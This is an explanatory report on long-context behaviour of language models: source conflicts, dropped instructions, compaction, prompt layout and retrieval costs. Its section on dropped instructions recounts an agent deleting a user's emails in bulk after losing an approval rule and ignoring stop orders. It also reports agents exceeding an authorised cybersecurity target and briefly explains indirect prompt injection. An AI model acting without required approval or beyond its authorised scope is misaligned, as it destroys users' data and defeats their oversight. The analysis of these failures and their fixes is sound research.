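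The best model for a job also depends on how often the documents are right. In *ClashEval*, Claude Opus was right in 74.3% of conflicts and GPT-4o in 61.5%, assuming the document is right in half of them and the model's own knowledge in the other half. If the document were right in 95% of conflicts, the same table would give scores of 88.5% and 87.4%, and a program that always copied the document would beat both with 95%. Resistance to false text therefore matters much more on the open web than in a well-kept company archive.

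A developer usually knows more than the model about where a text came from, and can say in the prompt which source should take precedence. For a signed contract, the developer might tell the model to answer only from the contract and to abstain if it doesn't settle the question. For a web page, the developer might warn the model that the page could be wrong and ask it to report any disagreement. Outside text can also contain instructions, which need separate rules about whom the model should obey. When an answer matters, the user can also ask the question without the document and compare the two replies. This can reveal a conflict the model didn't mention, though it won't establish which reply is right.

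## Why instructions are dropped in long conversations and agent sessions

Suppose a manager asks an agent to handle correspondence about a services contract and adds, "Don't send anything to the supplier until I approve it." The agent may then read hundreds of emails over several hours. The rule is only about a dozen tokens in a growing context, and it works only if those tokens influence the model every time it could message the supplier.

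An instruction can stop working in four ways. Later text can outweigh it, or the model can build on a mistake from early in the session or take a later message as replacing the instruction. The software can also delete the instruction when it shortens the session to free up space. The experimental evidence is clearest for deletion.

### Outweighed by later text

Most of what an agent reads is tool results, which rarely mention the user's rules, and every added token competes with those rules for attention. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites Gamage's finding that models follow prohibitions less reliably as a conversation gets longer, which Gamage attributed to diluted attention. It also cites Dente, Satriani and Papotti, who found that coding agents break more structural rules as requirements accumulate. Prohibitions may be especially vulnerable because the work repeatedly refers to what the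 user wants built but not to what the user has forbidden.

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents on 15 office tasks while increasing the amount of data they had to work through. In one task, the agent collects final-exam details from a course website and emails and enters them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same, but the text an agent would have to read to see all the data grows from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each model made 75 attempts at each length, and an attempt succeeded only if the final files and databases were correct.

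| Model | Window | 8K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

In some of the failures, the agent dropped an instruction. One task told the agent to add its results to an existing file without changing the column names, but the agent never opened the file and made up its own names. Other failures had different causes. One agent stopped after looking at the first 100 of more than 200 products, and another read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. The scores therefore don't measure how often other text outweighed an instruction.

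These results don't isolate the effect of length either. A larger environment can contain more exams to enter, and one wrong entry fails the whole attempt. The researchers also cut the oldest text when the total exceeded a model's window, which could have affected Claude and DeepSeek in the longest tests. Missing text can't be the main cause of the lower scores, however, because Gemini's score fell from 64.0% to 17.3% even though its window was large enough for all the text.

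Newer models do much better. MiniMax M3 scored 49.3% at 256,000 tokens, compared with 5.3% for the older M2.1. *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Max scored 86.7% at 128,000 tokens and 65.3% at 256,000 in an agent that periodically summarised its history. When the same model handled tool results through code, so that most of the text never entered its context, it scored at least 85% at both lengths. This suggests that much of the drop at 256,000 tokens came from the amount of text in the context. *Beyond Memory* (2026) also found that success generally declined with length on three models.

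A model can keep following a single clear prohibition even in a long context. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), an agent received the rule "don't act until I tell you to" and then read emails until its context passed 100,000 tokens. It deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions while the rule was still in its context. The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, so stronger models should be able to do this too.

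### Building on an early guess

A model can also fail to follow a requirement because it has already committed to an answer. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 prompts for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving school mathematics problems, and split each into pieces ("shards"). One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will take until Jay is ready, then gives the other facts in separate messages. If the melting comes last, a model that has already answered "three hours" must change its answer to five.

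Another model played the user and revealed at most one shard per message. The researchers tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025. They ran each prompt ten times in each of three forms: the original, all the shards in one message, and the shards spread over a conversation. Models kept 95.1% of their original score on average when all the shards came in one message, so the rewording did little harm. They lost 39% when the shards were spread over a conversation. GPT-4.1's score on database queries, for example, fell from 93.0% to 46.0%. Most of these conversations were short, so long inputs can't explain the loss. In a smaller test of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting a prompt into just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

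Laban and colleagues divided the loss into ability and reliability, using the ten scores for each prompt:

- aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same prompt were now about 50 points apart. The researchers conclude that the models remained nearly as capable but became much less dependable.

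That division depends heavily on the definitions. Four of the six tasks are pass-or-fail. With ten attempts at such a task, the usual percentile calculation gives a model full aptitude even if it succeeds only twice, so a model that went from ten successes to three would show no loss of aptitude. The result shows that a correct answer usually remained possible, but it may have become quite unlikely.

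The best evidence that earlier replies do harm comes from a further experiment in which the user restated every shard in a single message at the end of the split conversation. GPT-4o then had all the information together, as in the one-message version, but its context also included the earlier conversation. It scored 76.6%, compared with 90.9% for the one-message version and 59.1% for the split conversation without the restatement. The restatement therefore recovered only a little more than half of the loss. The earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers, presumably caused the rest.

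Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied on those answers. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, which resembles the position bias in long documents. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, which left room for more assumptions that the models could later treat as the user's requirements.

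Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the underlying cause is a failure to work out what the user means. This fits the earlier findings, since a model that misjudges the user's intention will also answer too early. Training can help in either case. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to give the same answers when a prompt was split across a conversation as when they received it whole. The models reached 92% to 100% of their single-prompt performance.

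Newer models that haven't had this training still show the problem. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. The overall improvement may be smaller than the fall from 39% suggests, because The Decoder says the new loss is measured against the one-message version. Measured that way, the original loss would have been about 36%.

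The effect also varies by system. *SCB* (2026) repeated the test on models that listen and speak. Four commercial systems scored 5 to 25 points lower in conversation than with all the shards in one message. But GPT-4o Realtime scored higher in conversation than with the original prompt (76.6% against 70.0%), and a fifth system scored the same in all three forms.

### Taking a new message as a new task

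Sometimes a later message changes an earlier rule. If the manager writes "Send the reply about invoices," that approves one email, but the rule still applies to the others. Wang and colleagues define a side constraint as a user's requirement about how to do a task, which applies until the user changes or withdraws it or its scope ends. A model that treats each new message as a complete new task will drop constraints that still apply.

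OpenAI said in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra that the model makes this mistake less often than earlier ones, but gave no test result to support the claim. A fairly simple test would be to give a model a task with a rule, interrupt some runs with an unrelated question, and compare how often the model breaks the rule with and without the interruption.

The opposite error is to obey text that has no authority. A model asked to summarise a web page may follow an instruction it finds there. This is called indirect prompt injection. The risk is greater for agents, because they read a lot of text from strangers and can act on it.

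To reduce both kinds of error, developers train models to rank instructions by source. The system prompt, which holds the service operator's standing instructions, usually ranks highest, followed by the user's messages. Text from documents and tools ranks last, and the model should treat any instructions in it only as information. One way to teach this ranking is to create examples in which two sources conflict and reward the model for following the higher-ranked one. The ranking doesn't help when a user's new request conflicts with a rule the same user gave earlier, since both have the same rank.

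The closest current result in OpenAI's announcement comes from a cybersecurity test of whether models respect a task's limits. The task was very hard or impossible, and GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Both ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. This is a large improvement, but the test doesn't measure how a model ranks conflicting sources or whether it keeps to a limit after many later messages.

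### Deleted by compaction

Compaction replaces earlier parts of a long session with a summary to free room in the context window. The software usually triggers it when the context fills a set share of the window, such as 80%. A model writes the summary, and later responses depend on it instead of the original text. If the summary omits a rule, the model can't recover that rule from its context, however well it uses the context.

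Wang and colleagues show how this happens in one session of their inbox experiment:

1. The user asks the agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told.
2. The agent reads the inbox and complies with the rule.
3. The context passes 100,000 tokens, and the software has a model summarise the session.
4. The summary describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails and leaves out the need for approval.
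5. The user sends a message asking the agent to continue, and it deletes ten emails.

When agent software summarises a long conversation, the agent works from the summary, so a rule the summary omits can be lost. A rule in the system prompt is usually safer, because most agent software resends the system prompt with every request and summarises only the conversation. If the software summarises the system prompt too, its rules can be lost in the same way.

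The researchers based the experiment on a case from February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, quoted by Willison (2026). This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk. She sent several messages telling it to stop, then ran to the computer hosting it to shut the agent down.

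Yue says the agent lost her instruction during compaction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). This seems likely, but she was not certain that it was the whole cause. She had earlier deleted instructions telling the agent to be proactive and said she might have missed some, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports. Losing the original rule also doesn't explain why the agent continued despite her later orders to stop. Perhaps the software didn't pass those orders to the model while it was working.

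The experiment gives firmer evidence. The agent deleted emails without approval in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 after it. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries omitted the rule (37%), but in only two of the 25 whose summaries kept it (8%). The sample is effectively smaller than 100, because the sessions combine 20 random starting points with five ways of asking the agent to continue.

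Restating the rule right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The summary still described deletion as the task, so the agent may have taken the request to continue as permission to delete.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separated the effect of shortening the context from the effect of losing the rules that limit an agent's actions. Agents broke these rules in 0% of cases when given the full context or a summary that kept the rules, and in 87% when given a summary that omitted them. The researchers chose areas of work in which agents often fail, so 87% is not an estimate of the rate in normal use. But the comparison shows that compaction can be safe if the summary keeps the rules.

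### How often rules survive a summary

Estimates of how many rules remain after compaction vary widely. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined summaries written during real coding sessions and during ProgramBench, a test in which a model must rebuild a finished program. For ProgramBench, which has three rules against cheating, the table converts the average number of rules dropped into the share kept.

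| Rules | Who or what wrote the summary | Kept after one compaction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted into long chats and agent sessions | Average of several methods | 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| From real requests to fix software | Best of several methods | 28.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| Against cheating on ProgramBench | GPT-5.3-Codex | 9% | *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* |
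| Against cheating on ProgramBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83% | *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* |
| From users in real coding sessions | Coding agents in use | about 81% | *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* |

The 17% average is a poor predictor of how a good product would perform. It includes two simple methods that kept almost nothing, one of which retained only the last five turns. Most of the others used open models, some of them small. Each long chat also joined an average of 128 separate conversations on similar topics, with the rule in the first. A person summarising such a chat might assume the rule no longer applied. GPT-5.4-mini, the only closed model in the test, kept between 6.7% and 98% of the rules, depending on the kind of session and the summary prompt.

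The choice of model matters. On ProgramBench, GPT-5.3-Codex dropped all three rules in 80% of its summaries, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The summary prompt contained an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist, so such an instruction isn't always enough. Both models are several generations old, and these figures may not hold for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

The figure for real coding sessions comes from 269 constraints in 44 sessions, with a model judging whether each one survived. It is the most relevant to ordinary use, but it averages over kinds of instruction that survived at different rates. Summaries dropped rules about how to work or what not to do about six times as often as specifications of what to build. Wang and colleagues also found that rules about process survived least often. A summary written to help an agent finish a task will naturally describe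 the task, and a rule such as "ask me first" doesn't help finish it.

A long session may go through several compactions. If each one kept 81% of the remaining rules at random, 53% of the original rules would survive three compactions and 35% five. The real decline is probably slower, because a rule clear enough to survive one compaction is more likely to survive the next.

Users can make rules slightly more likely to survive compaction. In one set of agent sessions, calling a rule "an important constraint" raised the share of rules that gpt-oss-120b kept from 24.4% to 38.3%. Repeating a rule also helped and, in most kinds of session, so did stating it later. Compacting sooner helped much more. In the same kind of session, up to about 90% of rules survived when the text was only 10,000 tokens long, although compacting that early means compacting more often.

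The most effective remedy Wang and colleagues tested was to keep the rules separate from the summary process. A small model read only the user's messages, copied any lasting rules to a list, and added the list to the context after each compaction. The list captured over 90% of the rules. When the model was given a choice between an action that obeyed the rule and one that broke it, compliance rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

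## How the layout of a prompt changes the result

Two prompts can contain the same documents and ask for the same thing, yet get different answers because of their order and wording. Suppose a search of the services contract file returns ten documents, and the manager writes this prompt:

```
What is the notice period? Do not infer anything.

[ten documents without titles, closest match first]
```

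The first passage in the prompt is clause 14.2, which gives thirty days. The amendment that changes "thirty" to "ninety" comes sixth because it shares so few words with the question, and the definition of "day" as "business day" comes eighth. Another passage is an unsigned draft. The prompt contains everything a model needs to find the right answer, which is ninety business days. Some advice on arranging such a prompt comes from controlled tests, some comes only from the companies that make the models, and some applies mainly to models that few people still use.

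### Where the question goes

Because tokens can't attend to later ones, the order of a prompt determines what information the model can use as it processes each part. Putting the question first lets the model use it while processing the documents. Putting the question last lets the model use the documents while processing the question, and the answer then starts right after the request. Either order could work better.

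Developers give conflicting advice on where to put instructions in a long prompt. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the current guide to Claude models, recommends placing long documents above the question, instructions and examples. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* also places the question after the data. An OpenAI help article recommends putting instructions at the beginning. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* reports that instructions worked best when placed both above and below a long text, and that above was better than below if they appeared only once. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives no advice on where to put documents.

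Only Anthropic has published a figure for the gain from putting questions at the end of the prompt. An earlier guide, *Long context tips*, gave the improvement as "up to 30% in tests", but didn't describe the tests or name the models. The figure is a best case and predates models that reason by default. It dates from August 2024 or earlier, since Willison (2024) quoted it then in *Long context prompting tips*. Anthropic still gave it in June 2026, but the current guide recommends the same layout without it.

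In independent tests, models mostly do better when the question comes last. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) compared putting the passage before and after the question, using ten open models and 5,928 reading-comprehension questions, and the models did better with the passage first. The result was the same with retrieved passages. But *Ref-Long* (2025) found that the better order differed even within one model family. Llama 3.1 8B did better with the question after the documents, while the 70B version did better with the question before them.

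*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on recent models. In its experiments, a school mathematics problem appeared either in the middle or at the end of a longer prompt. The table shows accuracy when the rest of the prompt was about 8,000 tokens of other, unanswered mathematics problems. All the models except GLM-5.1 had their thinking mode on.

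| Model | At the end | In the middle | Twice in the middle | In the middle and at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 44% | 68% | 100% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 64% | 86% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 68% | 72% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98% | 78% | 84% | 98% |

A second copy of the problem in the middle recovered only part of the loss, while a copy at the end recovered nearly all of it, so position matters as well as repetition. With only 50 problems per setting, small differences mean little. The fix was less reliable on longer inputs. At 64,000 tokens, two of the four older models tested still scored 10 to 12 points lower than they did with the problem at the end.

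Among five older models, 76% of wrong answers to a problem in the middle of the prompt matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% when the problem was at the end. The models seem to have answered the wrong question. Ordinary Wikipedia and news text barely reduced these models' accuracy at 8,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the losses may come more from competing questions than from position.

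*Lost in the Noise* (2026) describes a similar mistake in reasoning models, which tended to answer the last message of an unrelated chat history when that history came after the question. Putting the request before a contract probably does little harm because a contract contains few questions, but a file of emails may contain dozens, so the manager should put the request after them.

### Giving the model a second reading

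A prompt can also put the question both before and after the documents. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, the model receives the whole prompt twice in a row. In a prompt of n tokens, the token at position i can attend to i tokens. In the second copy, the same token can attend to n + i tokens, including the entire first copy. The model therefore processes the documents and the question a second time with the whole prompt in view.

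In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested prompt repetition in February and March 2025 on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They counted a win or a loss only when the difference was statistically significant at the 10% level.

| | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told not to reason | 47 | 0 | 23 |
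| Told to think step by step | 5 | 1 | 22 |

One task gave a list of 50 names and then asked for the 25th, so the model processed the list before it reached the question. Repeating the prompt raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21.33% to 97.33%. The gains on ordinary multiple-choice questions were smaller, especially when the question already came before the options. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length as the repeated prompt did not help, so the benefit comes from the repeated content.

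If repeating the prompt had no effect, a 10% significance threshold would still produce about seven significant results in 70 tests, split between wins and losses. The actual result, 47 wins and no losses, is too lopsided to be chance. In the 28 tests with step-by-step reasoning, chance alone would produce about three significant results, so five wins and one loss are weak evidence of any benefit. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because reasoning often begins by restating parts of the prompt, so the model already processes those parts twice.

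In the experiments on prompt repetition, models reasoned because they were asked to, so applying the result to models with built-in reasoning is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra can't run with reasoning switched off. Repeating the prompt is more promising for cheaper models such as GPT-6 Luna, where reasoning can be switched off.

Repeating only the question seems to do less. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that it did not change accuracy on three question-answering datasets. That suggests the benefit comes from rereading the documents, although the two studies used different tasks and models.

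### Ordering the passages

Search systems usually return passages in order of relevance. If a model uses the middle of its prompt worst, as *Lost in the Middle* reports, the most relevant passages should go at the start or the end.

*Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) repeated that test by moving one key document through ten positions while leaving the other nine unchanged. Pythia 2.8B, a small model from 2023, scored 5.2 points higher with the key document at the start than in the middle, and 7.5 points higher with it at the end than in the middle. Three larger open models also scored 4.1 to 7.6 points higher with it at the start than in the middle.

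The advantage depends on the rest of the prompt, so an order that helps with one template may not help with another. In a smaller sample, a different template reduced Pythia's advantage at the start from 7.0 points to 0.5. Behera and colleagues also tested a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text instead of attending to earlier tokens. It had no advantage at the start until they put the question both before and after the documents, which produced an advantage of 10.3 points. Putting the question first presumably helped the model keep the relevant early details.

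Other tests give conflicting results about which end is better. *BERAG* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL, a model for images and text, did best when the right document was among the first four of twenty. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025), the weakness in the middle was clearest in short inputs, while in longer ones accuracy fell as the relevant document moved towards the start. It is therefore safer to put the best passages last, next to the question, when the prompt is long and the model has a known position bias.

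This advice no longer applies to simple lookups in strong models. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) found no effect of position on how well Gemini 2.5 Flash retrieved single facts from inputs of almost a million tokens. The facts were unrelated and didn't conflict, so the result doesn't cover cases like a clause and its amendment. Position also made little difference to GPT-5.2 in the twenty-document test by Li and colleagues. The manager can instead put the documents in the order of the contract file, which makes it easier to see that the amendment came after the clause it changes.

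### Labels around the documents

When a prompt contains several documents without titles, the model has to infer where each one begins and ends, and it may be unable to tell a signed amendment from a draft. Anthropic recommends wrapping each document in XML tags, which are named markers at the beginning and end of a piece of text, and including the document's source.

Among the developers' guides, only OpenAI's for GPT-4.1 compares formats, and it gives no numbers. In OpenAI's long-context tests, XML tags worked well, as did plain lines giving an ID, title and content. JSON, a common data format, did "particularly poorly". OpenAI also warns that XML tags stand out less if the documents contain a lot of XML.

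The makers recommend this based on unpublished tests, and current reasoning models may handle any clear separator. Regardless of those tests, labeling each document with a number and a status also lets the manager write a rule about signed amendments and ask for the number of the document behind each answer.

### Quotations before the answer

Asking for relevant quotations first copies distant text to a place just before the answer. It also gives the reader something to check.

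Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (September 2023) reports a test in which researchers joined random sections of a US government publication into documents of roughly 70,000 to 95,000 tokens and asked multiple-choice questions about them. Claude Instant 1.2, a small model, did better in every comparison when the prompt told it to extract relevant quotations first. Adding example questions with correct answers to the prompt also helped when the examples were about other sections of the same document, but not when they were about general knowledge.

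The larger Claude 2's accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.1% with both quotations and examples. This removed 36% of its errors, but the test doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. Accuracy sometimes fell when the answer was at the very end of the document, perhaps because the examples pushed the answer further from the question.

Anthropic still recommends quotations for long documents but gives no newer figures. In an experiment by Du and colleagues, recitation also helped, with large gains for a small model and modest ones for GPT-4o. A model that reasons before answering can copy passages into its reasoning without being asked, so requesting quotations probably improves accuracy less now. One older version of the technique asks the model to write out its reasoning, and Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models may decline such a prompt. A request for quotations should therefore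 ask only for passages from the documents.

Quoting, like recitation, works only if the model finds every relevant passage. Google Cloud notes that Gemini 3 can stop at the first relevant match when a long text contains several, so the manager should ask for every passage that sets or changes the notice period.

### Telling the model what to rely on

Anyone can write an instruction that limits a model to the supplied documents, whereas context-aware decoding requires access to the model's internal scores. OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1 offers a strict and a looser version of this instruction. The strict version tells the model to use only the supplied documents and gives it a sentence to reply with when they don't contain the answer. The looser version lets the model add basic knowledge that it is confident about.

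The developers publish no measured gain for these wordings, but there is good evidence that such instructions can matter a great deal. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, telling GPT-5.5 to use its own knowledge nearly stopped it from adopting false sentences. The same instruction had much less effect on DeepSeek V3, so a developer can't assume that a wording will work on every model. The instruction also made models rely less on the text, and an instruction to follow the text more closely may have a different effect.

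The manager's instruction, "Do not infer anything", is too strict. Google warns that such blanket bans can stop Gemini 3 from doing basic arithmetic or combining information from different parts of a document. Working out the notice period requires combining the number of days in the amendment with the kind of day in the definition. Google suggests asking for deductions based only on the supplied text. Confusingly, the same guide's sample instruction for strict grounding forbids inferring anything from the supplied facts. That wording suits copying out data but could produce the wrong answer here.

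A prompt should also define what the model should do when evidence is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends this and warns against turning missing evidence into "a factual 'no.'" If the search had returned nothing about ending the contract, the model should have replied that these ten documents don't settle the question, not that the customer has no right to end it. Google proposes a separate first step in which the model checks that the information exists and stops if it doesn't.

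The placement of restrictions may matter too. Google reports that Gemini 3 can drop prohibitions, formatting rules and word limits that come too early in a complex request, and recommends putting them last. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 tended to follow the later of two conflicting instructions. Both developers reported these observations without publishing numbers.

### What layout does to the bill

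A token's keys and values depend only on the text up to that point, so a provider can store them and use them again for any prompt that begins with exactly the same text. This is called prompt caching, and it makes long prompts cheaper to reuse. Changing a word near the beginning makes the stored keys and values unusable from that word onward.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists $10 per million tokens for ordinary input, $12.50 for storing text for five minutes and $0.25 for reading it back. The table estimates the cost of asking 50 questions about the full 200,000-token contract, assuming the stored copy doesn't expire between questions. It ignores the few tokens in each question and the cost of the answers.

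| Layout | Input cost |
|---|---|
| Contract, question | about $5 |
| Question, contract | about $100 |
| Question, contract, question | about $100 |
| Contract, question, contract, question | about $105 |

If the contract comes first, the manager pays $2.50 to store it and five cents to reuse it for each of the other 49 questions. If a new question comes first each time, the manager can't reuse any of the contract. If the manager repeats the whole prompt, the first copy of the contract can be reused, but the second can't, because it follows a question that has changed. For a long document, repetition would have to improve the answers a lot to be worth twenty times the price.

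Repeating instructions at both ends costs little if the ones at the top never change, because they can stay cached. Sorting passages by relevance for every question breaks the cache, which is another reason to keep them in a fixed order. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* recommends putting reused content first, but supporting documents near the end because they often differ between requests. The two recommendations are consistent, because a contract is reused content when every question is about it, and so belongs first.

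### The rewritten prompt

The manager's prompt now looks like this:

```
Answer questions about a services contract from the documents below.
A signed amendment overrides the clause it changes.
An unsigned draft changes nothing.

<documents>
<document id="1" title="Definitions, page 6" status="signed">
...
</document>
[documents 2 to 10, in file order]
</documents>

What notice must the customer give to end the contract?
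First quote every passage that sets or changes this period,
with its document number. Then combine them into one answer.
Use only these documents for the contract's terms.
If they do not settle the answer, say what is missing.
```

| Change | Support | Value with current reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Question moved to the end | Controlled tests, including Zhang and colleagues | Clear when the text contains other questions, otherwise uncertain |
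| Question names the customer and the purpose | Tests of distractors on small open models | Plausible, since it rules out similar clauses |
| Documents in file order | Tests of position | Sorting by relevance is no longer needed for simple lookups |
| Tags and titles | Developers' advice | Unmeasured, but makes sources easy to identify |
| Quotations first | Anthropic's 2023 test | Probably a smaller gain in accuracy, still useful for checking |
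| Combining allowed, outside terms excluded | Developers' advice and a related experiment | Likely to matter, but varies by model |
| Fixed text first | Published prices | Large savings on repeated questions |

The gains from quoting, repeating and reasoning will overlap, because all three bring distant text closer to the answer. The manager could test the new layout by running the old and new prompts on twenty questions with known answers, including some that depend on an amendment and some that the documents can't answer.

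## Choosing, summarising and splitting what the model reads

The model can give the right notice period from the rewritten prompt only because a search had already found the amendment. Developers now use the term "context engineering" for choosing what a model reads at each step. It includes searching, deleting, summarising, keeping notes and dividing a task among several models. In most published tests, models that read selectively have done about as well as models that read everything, or better, often at a much lower price. The evidence for selective reading is weakest for tasks where the meaning of one part depends on all the others.

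### What the term means

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, published in September 2025, presents context engineering as the next stage of prompt engineering. A prompt engineer writes good instructions, usually once, but an agent produces new text at every step, so its developer also has to decide what stays in the context. The guide defines the goal as finding "the smallest set of high-signal tokens" that makes the desired outcome most likely. The term "context engineering" was widely used by November, when Willison quoted Matt Webb's variation, "context plumbing", for moving information from where it arises to where the model runs.

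Anthropic's aim is hard to meet because the value of a token often becomes clear only later. For example, the amendment on page 271 looks irrelevant in a search for "notice".

Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, recalls the hope in late 2024 that a large enough window would hold everything and make retrieval unnecessary. Breunig lists four ways a context can fail: an error gets in and the model keeps returning to it (poisoning), a long context outweighs what the model knows (distraction), irrelevant material influences the answer (confusion), or parts of the context contradict each other (clash). In an example of poisoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent many hours in the original Pokémon Red looking for tea to give a thirsty guard. The guard wants lemonade in that version and tea in a 2004 remake.

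### Retrieval or the whole text

OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so 20,000 tokens of retrieved passages cost 20 cents. The largest prompt Astra accepts, charged at the doubled rate for long prompts, costs about $18, or 92 times as much.

Husain and Clavié (2025), in *Stop Saying RAG Is Dead*, argue that million-token windows don't make it economical to put everything into every query. That is right for a large collection, but less so for one document that people ask about repeatedly. Sending the 200,000-token contract to Astra costs $2 the first time. Once OpenAI has stored it, each further question costs about 20 cents, the same as sending 20,000 tokens of new passages, so the manager saves nothing by retrieving passages instead.

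The accuracy of the two approaches is harder to compare. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) compared putting long documents straight into the prompt with giving them as files to an agent, which searched them with ordinary text commands and read a few thousand characters at a time. In the runs below, the agent's context was limited to 16,000 tokens. The AA-LCR test has 100 questions about sets of real documents averaging about 100,000 tokens, and the LOONG test has 1,600 questions about financial reports, legal cases and academic papers. Costs are for each whole test at list prices.

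| Test | Model | Score, whole text | Score, selective reading | Cost, whole text | Cost, selective reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR | Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.0 | 84.0 | $52 | $27 |
| AA-LCR | GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0 | 83.0 | $38 | $12 |
| LOONG | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1 | 79.3 | $1,368 | $502 |
| LOONG | GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.3 | 82.7 | $1,090 | $423 |

Selective reading cut the cost by between 49% and 69%. Its accuracy advantage was much smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol, the newer model, which suggests that stronger models benefit less from it. Some of the advantage may also come from having more room to reason. On AA-LCR, the models wrote about 3,000 tokens per question when they searched and fewer than 500 when they had the whole text.

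Belcak and colleagues report larger gains on artificial tests, but their token counts suggest that the comparison runs didn't include all the text. One of the tests, BABILong, hides short facts in books. The study used 550 BABILong questions at five lengths from 64,000 to a million tokens. The inputs would average about 250,000 tokens even if four of the five lengths had been 64,000, but GPT-5.6 Sol processed only about 126,000 per question. Either the software cut the longest inputs short or those requests failed. The same problem could explain why the model found only 80% of single needles in the study, although it does well on the much harder MRCR test at similar lengths.

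An agent that runs its own searches can also follow up on what it finds, which a single search before the prompt can't do. After a search for "notice" leads it to clause 14.2, the agent can search for "14.2" and find the amendment to that clause, which contains its number. Anthropic calls this approach "just in time" retrieval and warns that it is slower than fetching passages in advance.

A developer who keeps the single search has to decide how many passages to include. Each extra passage raises the chance of including the right one, but may itself be a lookalike. The invented numbers below show this trade-off for a model that is misled by lookalikes and one that isn't.

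| Passages | Chance that the right one is included | Accuracy if included, weaker model | Overall | Accuracy if included, stronger model | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 90% | 72% | 90% | 72% |
| 50 | 92% | 85% | 78% | 90% | 83% |
| 200 | 95% | 75% | 71% | 90% | 86% |

The weaker model does best with 50 passages, while the stronger one keeps improving as more are added. It therefore makes sense to retrieve more passages as models get better at ignoring those that only look relevant. Real models still have limits. For example, Gemini 3 Flash's performance fell steeply when its prompt contained 10,000 documents.

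### Clearing and compacting

Retrieval controls what enters the context at the start. An agent also fills its context as it works, mostly with tool results. The least drastic way to free space is to delete old results. Suppose the manager's agent has read 200 emails and noted which ones need a reply. The software can remove the text of the emails and keep the agent's own messages. Anthropic calls this one of the safest forms of compaction, since an agent rarely needs to see an old result again, but gives no measured gain. The agent loses every detail that it didn't write down, though it can usually open the email again. Deletion also breaks the prompt cache from the first deleted result onward.

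Full compaction replaces the conversation with a summary. In Claude Code, the model writes a summary that keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, then continues with that summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic advises developers to first make sure the summary captures everything relevant, then trim it.

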